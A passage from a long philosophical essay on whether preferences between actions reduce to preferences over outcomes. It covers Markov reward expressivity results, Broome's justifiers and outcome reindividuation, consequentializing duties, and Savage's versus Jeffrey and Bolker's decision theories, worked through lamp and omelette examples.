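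Abel and colleagues also give a method for deciding whether any Markov reward reproduces a given set of preferences between policies. For each policy, they calculate how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. Each preference between two policies then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

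They used the method to check how often no reward matches a task. Most of their test environments had four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies, and for each setting they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random. In nearly every setting, no reward matched some of the sets. The share that a reward could match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that such trends may not hold in other environments, and randomly chosen sets may not resemble the tasks that designers care about. But the experiment suggests that such tasks aren't confined to a few contrived cases.

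A preference between actions may also fit no single ranking of situations when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards: a task may match some reward in each of several environments without matching any single reward in all of them. The electrician's rewiring is a simple example for rankings. Before the rewiring, "press when off, wait when on" comes from the ranking on ≻ off. The rewiring makes pressing keep the lamp as it is and waiting switch it, so the same action preference then comes from off ≻ on. If an agent keeps this preference through the rewiring, some ranking fits it under each wiring, but no single ranking of on and off fits it under both.

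### Later results

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to match a reward. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives such conditions for sets of acceptable policies, and shows that a reward made up of several numbers can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the drinker, one number might count teas and the other coffees, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least one on each per day.

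Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining goals by policies. If a goal is just a policy, an agent needs only enough intelligence to carry the policy out. They also find it unsatisfying that in the example with the unreachable state, success depends on something the agent can never experience. They start instead from preferences between histories and gambles over them. These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can occur.

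They show that if the reward can depend on the whole history, the four standard axioms of expected utility theory are enough to guarantee that a suitable reward exists. These are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which requires that for any three items in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The reward for a step is then how much it adds to the utility of the history so far:

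reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

For the drinker, evening coffee would earn a reward after morning tea but not after morning coffee. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) also lets rewards depend on history and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for expected total reward to express an agent's goals. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that computing such rewards may require remembering everything that has happened.

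Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward. It requires that when the same first step is added to two histories, the difference in value between them stays the same or shrinks by a factor that depends only on that step. So the added step can weaken or cancel a preference between the histories, but it can't reverse or create one.

The drinker violates this axiom. She prefers evening coffee after morning tea, and evening tea after morning coffee. Whatever she would prefer if she had only an evening drink, at least one of the two morning drinks must reverse that preference, or create one if she had none. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences between histories match a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

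### Whether an irreducible preference is irrational

The drinker's preferences may still be rational. Suppose she gives a utility of 1 to any day with one tea and one coffee and 0 to any other day, and ranks gambles by her chance of a mixed day. She then satisfies all four standard axioms and violates only the fifth. There seems to be nothing wrong with wanting a change from what you had in the morning.

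Much the same is true of the agent that always presses. In each situation, its ranking of the two actions is complete and transitive. It could also rank histories by how many presses they contain and gambles by the expected number of presses, and these rankings would also satisfy the four axioms. The contradiction appeared only when we assumed that the agent judges each action by the situation it leads to, which is false if the agent likes the click. Similarly, a child who rides a merry-go-round gets off where she got on, but it would be odd to call her preference for riding incoherent for that reason.

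An irreducible preference can come from a mistaken belief about what actions do. Suppose someone wants light and wrongly believes that she must press a button at every step to keep the lamp on. She prefers pressing whether the lamp is on or off. With the transitions she believes in, pressing always leads to on and waiting always leads to off, so her preferences follow from on ≻ off. In fact, pressing toggles the lamp and waiting leaves it as it is. With these transitions, her preference when the lamp is off requires on ≻ off, and her preference when it is on requires off ≻ on, so no ranking of situations reproduces both.

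The arrows don't distinguish the person who wants light from the agent that likes the click, because both prefer pressing in both situations. If we explained to both how the button works, the person who wants light should stop pressing once the lamp is on. If she kept pressing while still insisting that she wanted only light, we could fairly call her irrational. The agent that likes the click would have no reason to change.

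## Counting the action as part of the resulting situation

No ranking of on and off reproduces the preferences of the agent that likes the click. But if the resulting situation includes the click, "on, after a press" and "on, after a wait" are different results, and the agent can rank one above the other. Modellers often define the result this way when an agent seems to care about more than how things end up. Hausman, for example, could do so for Ann's promise to her uncle.

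### Recording the action and the starting point

In the full form of the repair, each result consists of the starting situation, the agent's action and the resulting situation. The lamp example then has four results instead of two.

| Starting situation | Result of pressing | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| off | (off, press, on) | (off, wait, off) |
| on | (on, press, off) | (on, wait, on) |

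The agent only chooses between results in the same row, because neither result in the second row is available when the lamp is off, and neither result in the first is available when it is on. An agent that always presses must rank (off, press, on) above (off, wait, off), and (on, press, off) above (on, wait, on). These requirements have no result in common, so they can't conflict. "Always wait" fits a ranking for the same reason, and so do the two patterns that already fitted a ranking of on and off.

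The method works for any finite number of situations, provided the agent can rank its actions in each. For each starting situation, we list the available results in the order in which the agent ranks the actions that produce them. We then join the lists end to end, in any order. The combined list is a ranking of all the results, and applying the reduction rule to it recovers the agent's indexed preference.

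In general, the description of the resulting situation must include both the action and the starting situation. For the agent that prefers its left hand, it must include the action, since pressing with either hand takes the lamp from off to on. For the lamp with a red, a green and a blue button, it must include the starting colour, since the red button leads to red whatever the colour was before. A ranking of results still reproduces just six of the 216 strict tables if we record only which button the agent pressed, but it reproduces all of them if we also record the starting colour.

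We could stack the lists in any order because the agent's choices don't determine how it ranks results from different starting points. The lamp's four results form six pairs, and the agent faces a choice between the results in only two of them. Each of the four strict action preferences fits six of the 24 strict rankings of the four results.

### A claim that fits everything

The claim that an agent's choices follow a ranking of results can be wrong if the results don't include the action taken. It rules out two of the four strict patterns for the ordinary lamp and 210 of the 216 for the three coloured buttons. Once the action counts as part of the result, the claim rules out none. Observing the agent then can't support the claim, because it would fit whatever the agent did. The same objection comes up in the debate over whether coherent artificial agents must pursue outcomes.

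Counting the action as part of the resulting situation also makes the ranking less useful to the agent. If the agent ranks only on and off, it can place a new action, such as pulling the lamp's cord, by its result alone. Under the full description, pulling the cord in the dark leads to (off, pull, off), which isn't in the old ranking, so the agent has to work out separately whether it would rather pull or wait.

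Philosophers have mostly discussed this drawback in connection with circular preferences. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines a case that the philosopher John Broome published in 1991. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for home. His preferences violate transitivity, though each of his reasons makes sense.

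The usual defence of Maurice splits "home" into two outcomes, depending on what he turned down. His preferences then form a line:

home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (mountains refused).

The offer in front of Maurice plays the same role here as the starting situation did in the lamp example. Broome worried that this defence works for anyone. Filipović illustrates the worry with Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about which shares he sees side by side. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become transitive too, and the same method works for any circular preferences.

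Broome aimed the argument at a view that goes back to David Hume, on which no preference is irrational by itself and a set of preferences is irrational only if it is inconsistent. If we can redescribe every set as consistent, then no preferences are irrational on this view.

Redescribing outcomes can also reconcile choices with axioms other than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Allais paradox, in which people make two choices between lotteries with 100 tickets. In the first choice, one lottery pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice replaces the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing in both lotteries, which leaves 34 tickets for $2,400 against 33 for $2,500. Many of the same people then choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize.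 No utilities for the three sums fit both choices, because both lotteries changed in the same way. But winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may bring regret. If we count "nothing, with regret" as a fourth outcome and give it a low enough utility, both choices maximize expected utility.

### Broome's limit

To stop the redescriptions, Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier and may count staying at home as two outcomes. If it isn't cowardly, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are irrational. Broome also offered a second version that lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between any two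 that don't differ by a justifier. The two versions have the same effect because Maurice can avoid circular preferences only by preferring one way of staying at home to the other.

Either version gives transitivity some content, but a Humean can't accept either. Both imply that it can be irrational for Maurice to prefer one thing to another even when the preference is consistent with everything else he wants. Broome took this as an argument against Hume, but someone who finds Hume's view more plausible than Broome's principle can take it as an argument against the principle.

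It is also hard to say what counts as a justifier. In Filipović's version of Broome's case, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that Maurice can reasonably care about, which is what the principle was supposed to tell us. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's dislike of seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen doesn't.

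Herb may be a weaker example than Filipović needs, though. If Herb wants only a higher return, then Fiat shares are worth the same to him whatever they are paired with, and we can show that he is irrational by his own aim, without appealing to Broome. If the pairing does matter to him, then he wants something besides a higher return, which is odd but not obviously irrational.

James Dreier tried to keep both Hume's view and a transitivity requirement that rules out some preferences. He would ask Maurice to compare "home, Rome refused" with mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, because staying home when mountaineering is available means refusing it. Dreier thinks that Maurice can still imagine staying home without the cowardice and say which he would like more. If he says home, the distinction between the two ways of staying home is genuine, and if he says mountaineering,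 his preferences are intransitive. In the lamp example, this means asking the agent about the four pairs of results that never come up as a choice. Savage's theory provides some precedent, since it requires agents to rank acts that give the same consequence whatever happens, and few real acts do.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle as Maurice's but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Mauricette would rather ski than stay at home whatever else she had turned down, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her reasons seem as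 good as his. Her preferences can be ranked without a cycle if we split Rome instead of home. Dreier could test every possible split, but he would have to ask people for a great many comparisons they will never face. Filipović adds that the test doesn't rule out Herb's preferences, since he can easily say that he would prefer "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen.

Mamou would take the question out of decision theory. In his view, the theory always assumes that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about. By its standards, Maurice is irrational if the description has one "home" and rational if it has two. The theory doesn't determine which description is right, and Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of representation. This tells us where the problem belongs, but Filipović objects that it doesn't solve it. Herb would say that the pairing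 matters to him, so a description that includes everything he cares about includes the pairing.

Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some areas of life. It might apply to people buying shares but not to people choosing holidays. Transitivity would remain a strong requirement where it applies, but someone would have to say where that is, and the answer will presumably depend on whether the people concerned have good reasons for caring about what they turned down. We would therefore still have to answer Broome's question about which differences matter, but as a question about areas of life.

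### Sen's outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes helps with Maurice's case. A culmination outcome is only what the agent ends up with. A comprehensive outcome also includes how it came about, such as who made the choice and what else was available. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing.

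Mamou retells one of Sen's examples. A friend invites you to dinner, lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and eats the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness you choose a small apple over a big one. If the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, your preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if the outcomes also include what you left for your friend, because "a big apple, leaving a small one" can then rank at the bottom and "a big apple, leaving an orange" at the top.

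Who chooses can also matter. If your friend put the big apple on your plate and kept the small one, you might be delighted. You would both end up with the same fruit as if you had grabbed the big one yourself.

Sen thought that people who choose in this way can still be maximizing something, but that economists would have to give up some regularities they usually expect in choices. For example, they assume that if someone picks the small apple when the big one is available, she won't pick the big one over the small one on another occasion. That assumption is false if her friend sometimes chooses for her and accepting the apple he offers counts as picking it.

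Another reason the act of choosing matters, according to Sen, is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. The enlarged description handles this badly, because a modeller who builds a ranking from a forced choice between the pyramids and the panda will put one result above the other even if the person who chose still has no idea which loss would be worse.

Politeness is a better reason for splitting an outcome than Herb's feelings about Fiat, and we don't need a theory of which feelings are rational to explain why. The description "leaving my friend the worse one" applies to more than apples. If you avoid doing that out of politeness, you will probably also take the smaller slice of cake and the chair with the broken spring, and if you don't, that is some evidence that politeness wasn't your reason. "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" applies only to the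 choice that Herb's defender introduced it to explain.

### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about cases like that of Ann, who goes to the cemetery because she promised to. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Theories with duties seem to differ, since they forbid or require some actions even when complying doesn't lead to the best outcome. But a philosopher can "consequentialize" such a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject defines this as finding a ranking of outcomes that makes act-consequentialism agree, or nearly agree, with the theory about what is right in every possible world.

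*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* grants, for the sake of argument, Dreier's thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act. In the paper's example, the counterpart of a ban on lying is, roughly, that each agent should count her own lies as infinitely bad.

Killing is a harder case. Suppose Ana can stop five strangers from each murdering someone, but only by murdering one person herself. Many people think she must not do this, even though it would mean fewer murders. A ranking of outcomes matches their view only if it records who does the killing and puts five murders by the strangers above one murder by Ana.

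Now suppose Ben, one of the five, is the one choosing. If he refuses to kill, the others lose their nerve, but Ana still commits her one murder. Like Ana, Ben must not kill, so for him the outcome in which Ana commits her murder has to rank above the outcome in which the five commit theirs. That reverses the order Ana's case required. Consequentializers such as Dreier and the philosopher Douglas Portmore can respond by giving each agent a separate ranking, in which that agent's own murders are especially bad.

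The ranking also has to vary with time, not only with the agent. Suppose Ana poisoned five people yesterday and can save them today only by murdering a sixth. She will have committed five murders if she does nothing and one if she saves them, so murdering the sixth person comes out better on a ranking that counts only her own murders. Someone who thinks that she still must not kill needs a ranking on which a murder she commits now is worse than five she has already set in motion.

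But an agent at a given moment faces only one choice. If every agent may have a new ranking at every moment, no two choices have to fit the same ranking, as with the lamp's separate rows. A consequentializer therefore has to explain what makes the rankings more than a record of the verdicts. In the Daily Nous post *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore answers that they give the order in which the agent *ought* to prefer the worlds she could bring about. He defines deontology by its restrictions on what each agent may do and by their basis in a duty to respect persons. On these definitions, deontology and act-consequentialism can both be true.

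That seems a fair way to define the terms, but anyone who adopts it concedes a lot to believers in duties. They can agree that Ana ought to prefer the world in which five strangers commit murder, and explain this ranking by her duty not to murder, since murdering someone fails to respect him.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that some moral theories have no consequentialist counterpart. He starts from the idea that consequentialists tell everyone to maximize the good, breaks consequentialism into three conditions, and describes theories that violate each.

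- Agent neutrality means that everyone's duties come from the same ranking. The verdicts on Ana and Ben violate it.
- The second condition rules out moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Suppose someone has promised the same evening to two friends, and a theory condemns her whichever friend she visits. No ranking can agree, because one of the two outcomes must be at least as good as the other.
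- Brown calls the third condition dominance. Roughly, it requires verdicts about different choices to fit into one order. A theory whose verdicts went round in a circle, as Maurice's preferences do, would violate it.

Enlarged descriptions can get around two of these conditions. If each outcome records who was choosing, when, and between which options, no outcome appears in more than one choice, so verdicts on different people or different choices can't conflict. For each choice, we can rank the permitted options equally at the top and the forbidden ones below, then stack the lists as before. This gives a single ranking for any theory that always permits something, at least when the options are finite in number. Theories with dilemmas still can't be restated, because no extra detail can make every option worse than some other. How many other theories can be restated depends on how much about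 the choice an outcome may record.

Absolute prohibitions are one difficulty that remains even when situations can be described in unlimited detail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, then any action with the slightest chance of killing someone has an expected utility of minus infinity. A road with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident then ranks equally with a road where the chance is one in a thousand. We could instead rank actions first by their chance of killing someone, and use other considerations only to break ties. But that would forbid a driver from taking a very slightly riskier road, even to get an injured friend to hospital. The article suggests that these problems may just show that theories with absolute prohibitions need more work. That seems right, because people who believe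 in absolute prohibitions have to say something about risk whether or not their theory is expressed as a ranking.

Another difficulty concerns good deeds beyond the call of duty. Many people think that it would be better to give away half your savings but that you are allowed to keep them. If giving ranks higher, act-consequentialism makes it compulsory, and if the two options rank equally, giving isn't better. Portmore and Seth Lazar have proposed solutions that separate the moral ranking from the sacrifice an act requires of the agent. These solutions need more than a single ranking of outcomes to determine which acts are permissible.

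### Reduction or relabelling

Under the full description, the link between the two kinds of preference is

(s, a, r(a, s)) ≻ (s, b, r(b, s)) exactly when a ≻<sub>s</sub> b.

This is relabelling, because we can write down the left side by copying the right without using the transitions. The copying would work just as well if we had got every transition wrong. By contrast, when we derived the same agent's preferences from "on ≻ off", we had to know what the button did, and a mistake about it would have given us the wrong answer.

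A less detailed description can be more useful. Suppose we record only what the agent did and whether the lamp ended up lit, leaving out whether it started lit. The ordinary lamp still has four distinct results, so all four strict patterns still fit. But the description now lets us predict the agent's choices after the electrician rewires the lamp so that pressing leaves it as it is and waiting switches it.

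| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| before rewiring | pressed and lit, or waited and dark | pressed and dark, or waited and lit |
| after rewiring | pressed and dark, or waited and lit | pressed and lit, or waited and dark |

After the rewiring, the agent faces the same two comparisons as before, but in the opposite situations. An agent that always pressed before should still always press, and one that pressed only in the dark should now press only in the light. There are 16 ways to combine a strict pattern before the rewiring with a strict pattern after it, and only four of them fit a single ranking of these results. If we also record the starting point in each result, every result after the rewiring is new, so all 16 combinations fit a single ranking.

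The predictions come from assuming that the agent cares about the same features in every choice. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, build a general model on features of this kind, which they call properties. In their example, the properties of a cake are being sweet and being healthy. An agent that attends to both might rank the combinations

sweet and healthy ≻ healthy only ≻ sweet only ≻ neither.

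When the agent attends only to sweetness, under the same ranking it prefers any sweet cake to any cake that isn't sweet, and is indifferent between two sweet ones. A single ranking of combinations of properties therefore gives the agent's preferences in all four states of attention (both properties, either one, or neither). The model could still become too flexible if a modeller could decide after each choice what the agent had been attending to. Dietrich and List discuss the objection that their account has so many degrees of freedom that no evidence could count against it.

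Describing Ann's preference by such features yields predictions that could be false. If she ranks results partly by whether she has kept her promises, she should also return a book she promised to return, even if its owner has forgotten lending it. Adding "promise kept" to the result therefore does more than relabel a single preference about a cemetery. But it doesn't reduce her preference between actions to a preference about what they lead to, because whether she has kept her promise depends on what she promised to do and whether she did it. Similarly, for the agent that likes the click, "pressed and lit" may appear in a list of results, but "pressed" still names an action.

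## Acts as functions, as propositions and as programs in decision theory

An agent that likes the click of a button cares about pressing it apart from what pressing leads to. Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty identifies an act with its consequences, so it allows this preference only if the click counts as one of them. Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker instead treated an action as a proposition, such as "I press the button", which an agent can rank alongside propositions about anything else. Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern start with actions written as small programs and construct the consequences afterwards.

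| | What an action is | What the agent ranks | What the theory derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | a function from states of nature to consequences | all such functions | probabilities of states, utilities of consequences |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | a proposition | propositions of every kind | probabilities and desirabilities of propositions |
| Blume, Easley and Halpern | a program built from named choices and tests | programs | states, consequences, probabilities and utilities |

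### Savage's omelette

In *Savage's Omelet*, Jeffrey quotes what he calls the only example in Savage's 1954 book. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that will be wasted if it isn't used in the omelette. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The table's columns are states of nature, which the cook doesn't control, and the numbers in brackets are illustrative utilities.

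| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

For Savage, each row is an act, and there is nothing more to the act than the row. If f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, the agent ranks acts by expected utility:

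f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(g(s)).

If the egg has a 90 per cent probability of being good, the bowl has an expected utility of 9, the saucer 8.8 and throwing the egg away 7.1. At 80 per cent, the saucer is best, with 8.6 against 8 for the bowl. With these utilities, the cook should use the bowl when the probability is above 7/8, use the saucer between 1/3 and 7/8, and throw the egg away below 1/3.

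Savage's theorem reverses this calculation, starting with a ranking of acts rather than with consequences. If the ranking meets his axioms, exactly one assignment of probabilities to states and one utility function (apart from the choice of unit and zero point) represent it in this form. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, quotes Savage's explanation of the ranking, which is loosely that a person prefers one act to another if he would decide on it when he had to choose between the two.

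Savage also needs preferences between consequences, which nobody chooses directly. He gets them from *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. If [c] is the constant act that always produces c, the agent prefers consequence c to consequence d exactly when it prefers [c] to [d].

Preferences between acts are the evidence from which the modeller derives preferences between consequences. But an act is a function whose values are consequences, so the modeller needs a list of consequences before there are any acts to rank. Those who hold that agents care about outcomes first can cite this definition, while those who want to start from actions can cite the evidence.

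The definition of an act also determines what Savage's theory implies about the agents with the lamp. If the only consequences are on and off, pressing with the left hand and pressing with the right are the same function, so no agent can prefer one to the other. Pressing and waiting are different functions, but one of Savage's axioms requires an agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. An agent that always presses violates this axiom, because it prefers the lamp on when it starts off and off when it starts on.

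### Acts that nobody could perform

In the simplest version of Savage's theory, every function from states to consequences counts as an act, and the agent must rank them all. The omelette table has six consequences and two states, so there are 36 such functions, of which the cook can perform three.

Some of the others are contradictory. Consider the constant act that always leads to a five-egg omelette and one wasted good egg. If the sixth egg is rotten, there is no good egg to waste. If we read the six consequences as complete descriptions, each fits only one state. The cook can't get a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten, or a five-egg omelette without waste if it is good. That leaves nine functions without a contradiction, none of them constant. The cook still cannot perform six of those nine, such as adding the egg straight to the bowl if it is good and throwing it away unbroken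 if it is rotten.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers consider these nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. A defender can reply that people can easily compare imaginary options. The cook can say whether she would rather have a six-egg omelette or a five-egg one without asking how either could come about. That's true, but Savage's ranking of acts was supposed to be about choices, and we learn from her answer only what she likes, not what she would choose, since nobody could offer her the choice.

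A modeller can avoid some impossible acts by describing consequences in less detail. If we record only the number of eggs in the omelette, throwing the sixth egg away results in five eggs in both states, so it is a constant act that the cook can perform.

Counting the action as part of the result has the opposite effect. If each consequence records both the act and the state, it can occur in only one state, so constant acts are impossible when there are two or more states. The number of impossible acts also grows quickly. Suppose the egg may be good, stale or rotten. Three acts and three states give nine consequences and 729 functions, of which 27 are free of contradiction and three are available. The lamp's enlarged results have the same problem. "On, after a press" can occur only if the lamp was off before, so no constant act has that consequence, and Savage's way of ranking consequences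 no longer works.

Later theorems need fewer acts. According to the encyclopedia, Richard Bradley got a similar result in 2007 without requiring every function to be an act, by adding structure to the things the agent ranks. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, showed that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent isn't indifferent between them and that we assign utilities only to gambles with finitely many results. This is a big improvement if the consequences include, say, winning ten dollars and winning nothing, but it doesn't help when every consequence includes the state in which it occurs, because then there are no constant acts.

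### Actions as propositions

Jeffrey found Savage's system unacceptable. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), he explains that he and Bolker took the objects of preference to be propositions, and treated the agent as part of nature and its actions as part of what is true or false about the world. "I break the egg into the bowl", "the egg is rotten" and "there is no omelette" are then the same kind of thing. He also discusses a compromise by Balch and Fishburn, in which the agent ranks act-event pairs. He praises them for dropping Savage's separate set of consequences, which he calls extraneous, but objects that they still treat acts and events as different kinds of thing.

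In this theory each proposition has a probability and a desirability, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. Suppose that A and B can't both be true. The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability:

des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

To apply this to the omelette, we give a probability to every combination of what the cook does and how the egg is.

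| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| bowl, good egg | 0.36 | 10 |
| bowl, rotten egg | 0.04 | 0 |
| saucer, good egg | 0.45 | 9 |
| saucer, rotten egg | 0.05 | 7 |
| thrown away, good egg | 0.09 | 7 |
| thrown away, rotten egg | 0.01 | 8 |

"I break the egg into the bowl" is true in the first two rows, so its desirability is (0.36 × 10 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.40 = 9. Breaking the egg into the saucer has a desirability of 8.8, and throwing it away has a desirability of 7.1. These values match the expected utilities in Savage's theory when the egg has a 90 per cent probability of being good.

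The same formula gives desirabilities to things the cook can't choose, such as 9.2 for "the egg is good" and 4.3 for "the egg is rotten". In Savage's theory the cook has no preference between these two, since neither is an act. Elliott describes Jeffrey's preferences as about objects of desire and Savage's as about objects of choice. He considers this a disadvantage of Jeffrey's theory for philosophers who hope to explain beliefs and desires in terms of behaviour, since no behaviour directly reveals whether someone would rather the egg were good.

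Actions and situations don't have to be translated into each other here. The desirability of an action is an average over more detailed propositions, each of which includes the action. Pressing with the left hand and pressing with the right are different propositions, so an agent can prefer one to the other even if both turn the lamp on. The preferences of the agent that always presses are also consistent. But the averaging formula rules out some other preferences. "I break the egg one way or the other" must rank between breaking it into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer, and with the numbers above its desirability is about 8.89.

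Preferences tell us less about beliefs in this theory than in Savage's. Elliott notes that two probability functions can fit all of an agent's preferences but disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. For example, suppose one agent gives "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten" a probability of ½ each and desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another gives them probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and desirabilities of ⅔ and −2. The average is 0 for both. We can convert all the first agent's numbers into the second's by the rule

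new P(A) = P(A) × (1 + ½ des(A)), new des(A) = des(A) / (1 + ½ des(A)),

which leaves every preference as it was, as long as nothing has an original desirability of −2 or lower. So the agents may have exactly the same preferences although one thinks a good egg three times as likely as a rotten one and the other thinks them equally likely. Elliott adds that Bradley's related theorem does determine unique probabilities.

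Another worry about ranking actions by desirability is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. If cheerful people tend to sing in the morning, "I sing this morning" may have a high desirability for someone who knows that singing won't cheer her up. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by desirability, but many philosophers prefer causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would bring about. Causal theorists such as James Joyce have also worked with Jeffrey's propositions, so treating actions as propositions doesn't settle this dispute.

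### Probabilities for one's own actions

The omelette calculation gave the cook a probability of 40 per cent for using the bowl. In 1977, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that it is absurd for someone to have probabilities for things entirely under her control. If the cook can use the bowl whenever she pleases, it is unclear what it would mean for her to be 40 per cent sure that she will. Philosophers call this view "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, it is an advantage of Savage's theory that its states do not specify what the agent does, so that her actions have no probabilities.

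Spohn extended the objection to consequences that depend on the action. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 10 per cent probability of no omelette if she uses the bowl, and is certain there will be one if she doesn't. If her overall probability for no omelette is 4 per cent, her probability for using the bowl must be 40 per cent. So if she has no probability for using the bowl, she can't have one for there being no omelette either.

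Elliott objects to Spohn's view that an agent has no probabilities for his own acts while he is choosing among them. Elliott is confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow, though whether he does depends partly on what he chooses. He also knows that he usually picks drinks with caffeine and occasionally surprises himself with herbal tea, and he sees no reason why he should lose this knowledge when someone offers him a drink. On Spohn's view, he can be confident today that he will choose coffee tomorrow, and confident afterwards that he chose it, but he must have no opinion while he is choosing. Elliott points out that conditionalisation, the usual rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, doesn't allow a probability to vanish and then come back with a different value.

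Spohn's best argument is that these probabilities play no part in choosing, so we have no reason to think they exist. The averaging formula partly supports him. The cook's 40 per cent probability of using the bowl cancels out when we calculate the desirability of using it, because only the proportion of that probability that goes with a good egg matters, and that is nine tenths. If she were only 4 per cent sure of using the bowl, the desirability of using it would still be 9. So the cook can compare the three actions without consulting her probabilities for them.

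An agent may still have probabilities for her own acts even though they play no part in choosing among them. Elliott replies that utilities for events play no part in choosing in Savage's theory either, yet people have preferences about the weather. Probabilities for acts also affect some of the other comparisons in Jeffrey's theory. "The egg is good" would be worth 10 to a cook who was certain to use the bowl, but only 7 to one who was certain to throw the egg away.

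Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that people have probabilities for their own actions but can't use them while deliberating. This view is more modest than Spohn's and seems more plausible. It doesn't count against Jeffrey, since comparing the available actions doesn't require using those probabilities.

### Richness, austerity and complete worlds

The post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* turns these complaints about Savage into two tests for any theory that treats the agent as part of the world. *Richness* requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever the agent thinks is impossible. Savage's theory fails richness because it assigns no probability to "I will use the bowl". It fails austerity because it requires the agent to rank acts the agent thinks are impossible, such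 as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does better on both tests. It requires only that an agent who ranks some propositions also ranks those formed from them with "and", "or" and "not", except contradictions. The agent's ranking need not include the rain that brings nuclear war. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel can't happen.

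The theory still has trouble with both tests. Its axioms require every proposition to be endlessly divisible into more detailed ones, so the agent has to rank infinitely many propositions, which isn't austere. Elliott adds that the axioms don't guarantee that the propositions in the model are the ones the agent has opinions about. Austerity can also exclude too much. If the cook is certain that she won't throw the egg away, then "I throw the egg away" has a probability of zero, and the averaging formula leaves its desirability undefined. But she may be certain because she has compared throwing it away with the alternatives. A reply below the post concedes that the theory can't recover every use of "what if" reasoning, but holds that it can recover many of the useful ones.

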